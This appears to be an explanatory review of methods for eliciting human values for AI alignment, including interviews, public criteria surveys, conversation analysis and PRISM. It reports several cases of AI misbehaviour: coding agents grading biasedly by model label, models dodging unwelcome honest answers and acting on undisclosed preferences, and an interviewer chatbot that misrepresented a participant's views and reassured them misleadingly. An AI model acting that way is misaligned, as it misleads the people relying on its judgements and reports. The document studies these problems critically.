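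The team found similar biases in coding agents, which graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Many of the biases in the study were small.

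Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested fitted utilities directly, including those for saving lives in different countries. They first replicated the coherence result on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, with utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the main test, the prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Other language models judged pairs of pieces without seeing the prompts:

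| Difference between the two prompts | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models did respond to harmful outcomes, so they were not ignoring what the sponsor would fund. But effort is only one way to act on a preference, and a person can prefer one charity and still write equally well for another. In an exploratory experiment, however, Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

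In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which extends the finding in *Utility Engineering* to choices with consequences. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The estimated effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Because the models had to choose one of two tasks, the study does not show how many would have said that either was fine.

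*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares standard preference questions with choices in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about a partner's payoff and the environment when answering the preference questions than when playing the games. Direct questions may therefore overstate how generous a model is in a game.

Both explanations of neutral answers are probably right, but for different preferences. The leisure and grading results show that models can act on preferences while claiming to be neutral or without disclosing them. The ranking of nationalities seems less likely to reflect a preference that models act on, because GPT-4o's ranking disappeared when a neutral answer was available, and Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of such rankings on effort. Neither result shows whether a current model would favour one nationality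 if it were distributing aid itself.

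## Asking people for their own values instead of offering a list

A neutral answer lets respondents refuse a comparison, but the designer still chooses what they compare. Some researchers instead ask people what matters to them and build the categories afterwards, as Freedman and colleagues partly did when they had people name attributes of kidney patients. Language models make this practical at a large scale, because they can interview people, merge similar answers and sort the results. They also take over many of the decisions about categories that a survey designer would otherwise make.

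### An interview about one case

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested *Moral Graph Elicitation* on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent wants a 10-year-old son to do his homework, and another user asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

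The team defines a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant to meet an old friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimate conversation counts as a value. Rules, goals and political slogans don't count, so the chatbot asks about the values behind them.

One participant began with "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it", and called abortion murder. The chatbot asked for a personal experience. The participant recalled a pregnancy scare at college, when they would have had an abortion, and said they had since matured in their faith and changed their mind. When asked further questions, they talked about their fear at the time, other people's feelings and the guidance they found in the Bible. The chatbot then wrote a card titled "Religious Adherence",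 under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

The participant agreed with the card only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked again. The participant refused. The chatbot then asked them to think only of their own conversations with ChatGPT, and they accepted, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them and ended the interview without adding the condition.

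The finished card therefore supports something the participant had explicitly rejected. It also leaves out their opening claim that the foetus has a soul and abortion kills it. The chatbot's reassurance was misleading too, because the method is meant to combine people's cards into a shared guide for training a model.

### Voting on which value is wiser

Participants next judged pairs of cards. GPT-4 picked two related cards and wrote a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, the narrator relies on discipline and feels exhausted, then discovers through a conversation about astronomy that curiosity works better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most people agreed, the team added an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows form the *moral graph*.

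The team used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the top cards. If participants judge card B wiser than card A, and card C wiser than card B, then B and C have each won one comparison. But PageRank passes credit from each card to the one judged wiser, so C also benefits from B's win. With the usual settings, C scores 0.47, B 0.34 and A 0.18.

The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants. After merging, the graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The team left out about 4% of comparisons because it could not resolve a conflict between two values. In a follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process.

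Participants also saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues elsewhere describe this 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. The answers about fairness don't support that stronger claim, since a voter can think an election fair without agreeing with the result.

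The agreement on wiser values also depends on the stories. The astronomy story presents discipline as tiring and curiosity as effortless. A story about someone who drifts between hobbies until they learn discipline might have won a majority too. Testing both versions on different participants would show how much the story matters. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model, and that they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people.

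GPT-4 also chose which pairs of cards to put into stories. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, so the 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. Many of the other pairs would make little sense because the two cards concern different requests, but a card that never appears in a story cannot rise in the ranking.

When participants chose cards that would be wise to apply to their request, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The team takes this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are too general to distinguish between situations.

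For comparison, the team ran two surveys of 300 people each, in which participants voted on one another's short statements, a format Anthropic had used to gather public principles for a chatbot. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation gave higher ratings on every relevant question, including whether their submissions expressed what they cared about. An attentive interviewer probably makes people feel better represented than a page of statements does, even if the final card misses something important.

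### Criteria written by the public

Another approach lets people state criteria after seeing some answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For requests on which people might reasonably disagree, participants ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored some prepared criteria and wrote their own. A model wrote three of the answers to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

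OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly reflects the ranking model itself, which had to interpret an often vague document and had already been trained on human preferences.

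A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated system did not make that inference. OpenAI adopted some proposals after an internal review, but did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

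In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from this survey into a separate dataset. For each request, participants had rated six prepared criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add others. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 criteria across 986 requests.

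The dataset has two versions. The full version keeps all the remaining criteria, even when they conflict. For the core version, language models merged similar criteria, under human review, and kept up to four highly rated ones that did not conflict.

This step can remove one or both sides of a disagreement. One request is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion that the answer should cover only those advantages and another that it should assess the effects on gender equality. Both had positive average ratings, but the core version keeps only the second. In another request, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women. Participants favoured both stating a clear moral objection and using a neutral, non-judgemental tone, but the core version includes neither.

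The full version has a different problem, which comes from the way the team scores answers. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A prepared criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people contributes 5 × 2 = 10. An added criterion contributes the same amount if the person who added it rated it 10. One person's strong opinion can therefore count as much as a moderate preference shared by 16 people, although nobody asked the other 15 about the added criterion.

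### Do people's own criteria predict better?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests. They recruited 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part in the original survey. Each person ranked three answers to a request. These were the original favourite and two rewrites of it by a model, one to meet more of the criteria and one to be more helpful and clear in general. People preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time for both versions of the dataset.

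The scores can match the combined ranking and individual choices at different rates because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, a score that always picks the majority's favourite matches the combined ranking every time but individual choices only 60% of the time. The scores therefore capture much of what the group wanted. They did less well on the original answers, where the full version matched the combined ranking 61% of the time and the core version 58%.

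None of this shows that people's own criteria work better than fixed ones. Hitzig and colleagues compared their scores with chance and with the agreement between raters, but not with a fixed list such as HelpSteer's five attributes. They also didn't separate the prepared criteria from those participants added, so we don't know how much people's own words contributed.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that asking people for their own values has a large advantage over offering a list. Its method learns a single bank of criteria from preference data and selects the most relevant ones for each request. On one benchmark, these criteria performed almost as well as criteria that people had written for individual requests. But all the training preferences came from one language model, so the learned criteria may reflect that model's biases.

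### Values found in Claude's conversations

Researchers can also look for values in text that nobody wrote for a survey. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025. They used a language model to remove those that were mostly factual, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described the values the assistant had shown in each conversation, using one to four words per value.

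This produced 3,307 different values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety". Software grouped similar values into 266 clusters, which the team combined into 26 larger clusters and then into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. Claude named the clusters, and researchers edited some of the names. The most common individual values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

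Such a long list can show distinctions that a short one would miss. Claude's references to autonomy included a patient's autonomy in healthcare and a team's autonomy at work. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The method also found rare, undesirable values such as "dominance", which led the team to conversations where users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards.

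However, the instructions influenced what Claude found by directing it to places where the assistant "endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them", so it is not surprising that helpfulness came first. Huang and colleagues also suggest that Claude may be inclined to notice helpfulness because its own training emphasised it.

To protect privacy, Claude was instructed to record only the values that users stated explicitly, but it could infer values from the assistant's choices. It found no values in 54.9% of users' messages and in only 1.4% of the assistant's. This gap doesn't show that Claude expresses values more often than people do, because the two counts follow different rules.

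Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. Outright errors are therefore unlikely, but many descriptions can be accurate at once. If the assistant suggests that an unhappy employee ask for a different role, "personal agency" and "professional growth" both fit. The high approval rate doesn't show that different extraction instructions would produce the same ranking of values.

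### What 1,500 people want from AI

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed open answers from PRISM, the earlier dataset with responses from 21 models. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, though all were English-speaking online workers. Each had written a few sentences, 40 words on average, about how an AI should always behave.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who asked for it used general words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, or relied on scientific procedures such as peer review. Still others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically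 incorrect.

When most experts agree but a minority does not, an assistant cannot satisfy both users who want it to report the consensus and users who want it to give every view equal weight. A labeller who prefers the "more truthful" answer could have either standard in mind, so a reward model trained on labellers of both kinds would receive contradictory examples of what "more truthful" means.

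People disagreed openly about some other values:

| What respondents mentioned | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Limits on what the AI will say or do | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Many answers also contained conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". People cannot state such conditions in a pairwise comparison between two finished responses.

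The categories came largely from an existing list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first let a language model build its own codes as it read, but the codes became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew. They then adapted ValueCompass, a framework based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, and added codes for human-like behaviour and relationship seeking. Some of the categories fit awkwardly. The researchers put requests for age-appropriate answers under "National Security Family", and nobody asked for the listed values of forgiveness or inner harmony.

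Two people independently coded a sample, and their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with the main coder was similar, at 0.51 across the whole dataset. The model assigned more codes than the main coder, but nine of their ten most common values were the same. The broad ranking of values is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

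### The same people's lists, ratings and comments

PRISM participants also rated the importance of each attribute on a fixed list, scored actual responses and commented on their conversations. Researchers can therefore compare what people wrote in their own words with how they rated the list. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 1,396 participants.

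On the list, people rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Most of those who didn't bring up truthfulness must therefore still have cared about it, much as parents may not volunteer values they would pick from a list.

But the list omitted length, which predicted ratings better than any other feature the team measured. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the rating by 5.56 points out of 100. The list also omitted formatting and refusals, which mattered too.

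People's comments filled part of this gap. Participants whose comments in other conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A difference of one standard deviation in these requests changed the effect of length by 0.78 points. Participants' priorities on the fixed list did not predict this effect. This is fairly direct evidence that open comments can reveal a preference a list leaves out.

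The list was still informative about the attributes it included. Participants who prioritized an attribute tended to give higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on it. This link almost disappeared when the team measured these attributes from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. Some apparent gaps between what people say they value and what they choose may therefore come from poor measures of the attributes.

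Personal information about a participant, whether from the list or from other conversations, improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate individual preferences well. Chen and colleagues found that their text-matching rules caught only about a fifth of the comments asking for shorter or longer answers. The rules missed indirect requests, such as asking for more examples.

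### Categories that respondents don't see

These methods remove the fixed list of answers, but each still has a category scheme. In the interviews, the scheme is the team's definition of a value. The participant who called abortion murder could talk about faith and fear, but a prohibition didn't fit the definition, so the chatbot kept asking for something else. A survey with the options "always wrong", "sometimes wrong" and "never wrong" would have recorded that participant's main point more faithfully.

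The rules for merging answers matter as much. Klingefjord and colleagues treat two cards as the same only if following either would mean paying attention to exactly the same things. They give three cards that could all pass for honesty, which are about admitting the limits of one's evidence, avoiding misunderstandings, and speaking in line with one's authentic self. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead counted all 729 requests for truthfulness together. If these had split evenly among three meanings, each meaning would have had 243 requests and ranked below six other values. Most of the 729 answers were too brief to divide this way, so even a careful coder could not tell which ranking is right.

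Broad codes can also hide the preferences that matter most in practice. The codebook for the 1,500 answers had no separate code for brevity, so requests for concise answers went under "interpretability", along with requests for transparency and for admitting uncertainty. Yet length was the strongest predictor of the same participants' ratings.

Survey respondents can see the options and object to them, but people whose own words are grouped into a cluster don't see the other entries or the instructions used to create it. Respondents to OpenAI's survey could see its prepared criteria, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these may have anchored people's thinking before they wrote their own.

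Open methods also take a lot of time. A median of 15 minutes per interview comes to roughly 125 hours for 500 people, and each interview produced a single card about a single request. The answers are hard to compare. If one person mentions privacy and another doesn't, the second may be indifferent to it or may not have thought of it. Estimating a trade-off weight requires many people to judge the same attributes, so somebody eventually has to turn the open answers into a common list.

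### Checking and redoing the categories

Researchers can reduce these problems by showing people the result. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whose cards had been merged with others whether the shared card still fitted, and 95% felt it represented them well. Fixed surveys rarely include this check. But it works only if an objection changes the card, and the participant in the abortion interview raised the same objection three times without success.

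Publishing each stage lets others try different categories. Hitzig and colleagues released the full list of criteria alongside the core version, so readers can see that the core version dropped the restriction to economic advantages. Huang and colleagues published their prompts and the 3,307 values with their frequencies, so anyone can group the values differently. But the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot extract the values again with new instructions. They would have to run the prompts on a public collection of conversations, which may have different users and requests.

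Where researchers have compared two schemes, the broad results were reasonably similar. The core and full criteria ordered about 90% of pairs of answers the same way, and the human and model coders found nearly the same top ten values. Neither comparison used a completely different set of categories, which would be a harder test.

The main advantage of open answers is that they preserve people's original words. Someone who doubts the "truthful" code can return to the 729 answers and separate requests for expert consensus from requests for all sides. A rating of 89 for "factual and informative" doesn't show which of these the respondent meant. Interview transcripts are less useful here because the chatbot's questions shaped what people talked about. A second team could still write new cards from the same transcripts, using a definition that allows rules and prohibitions, and ask participants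 which version they prefer.
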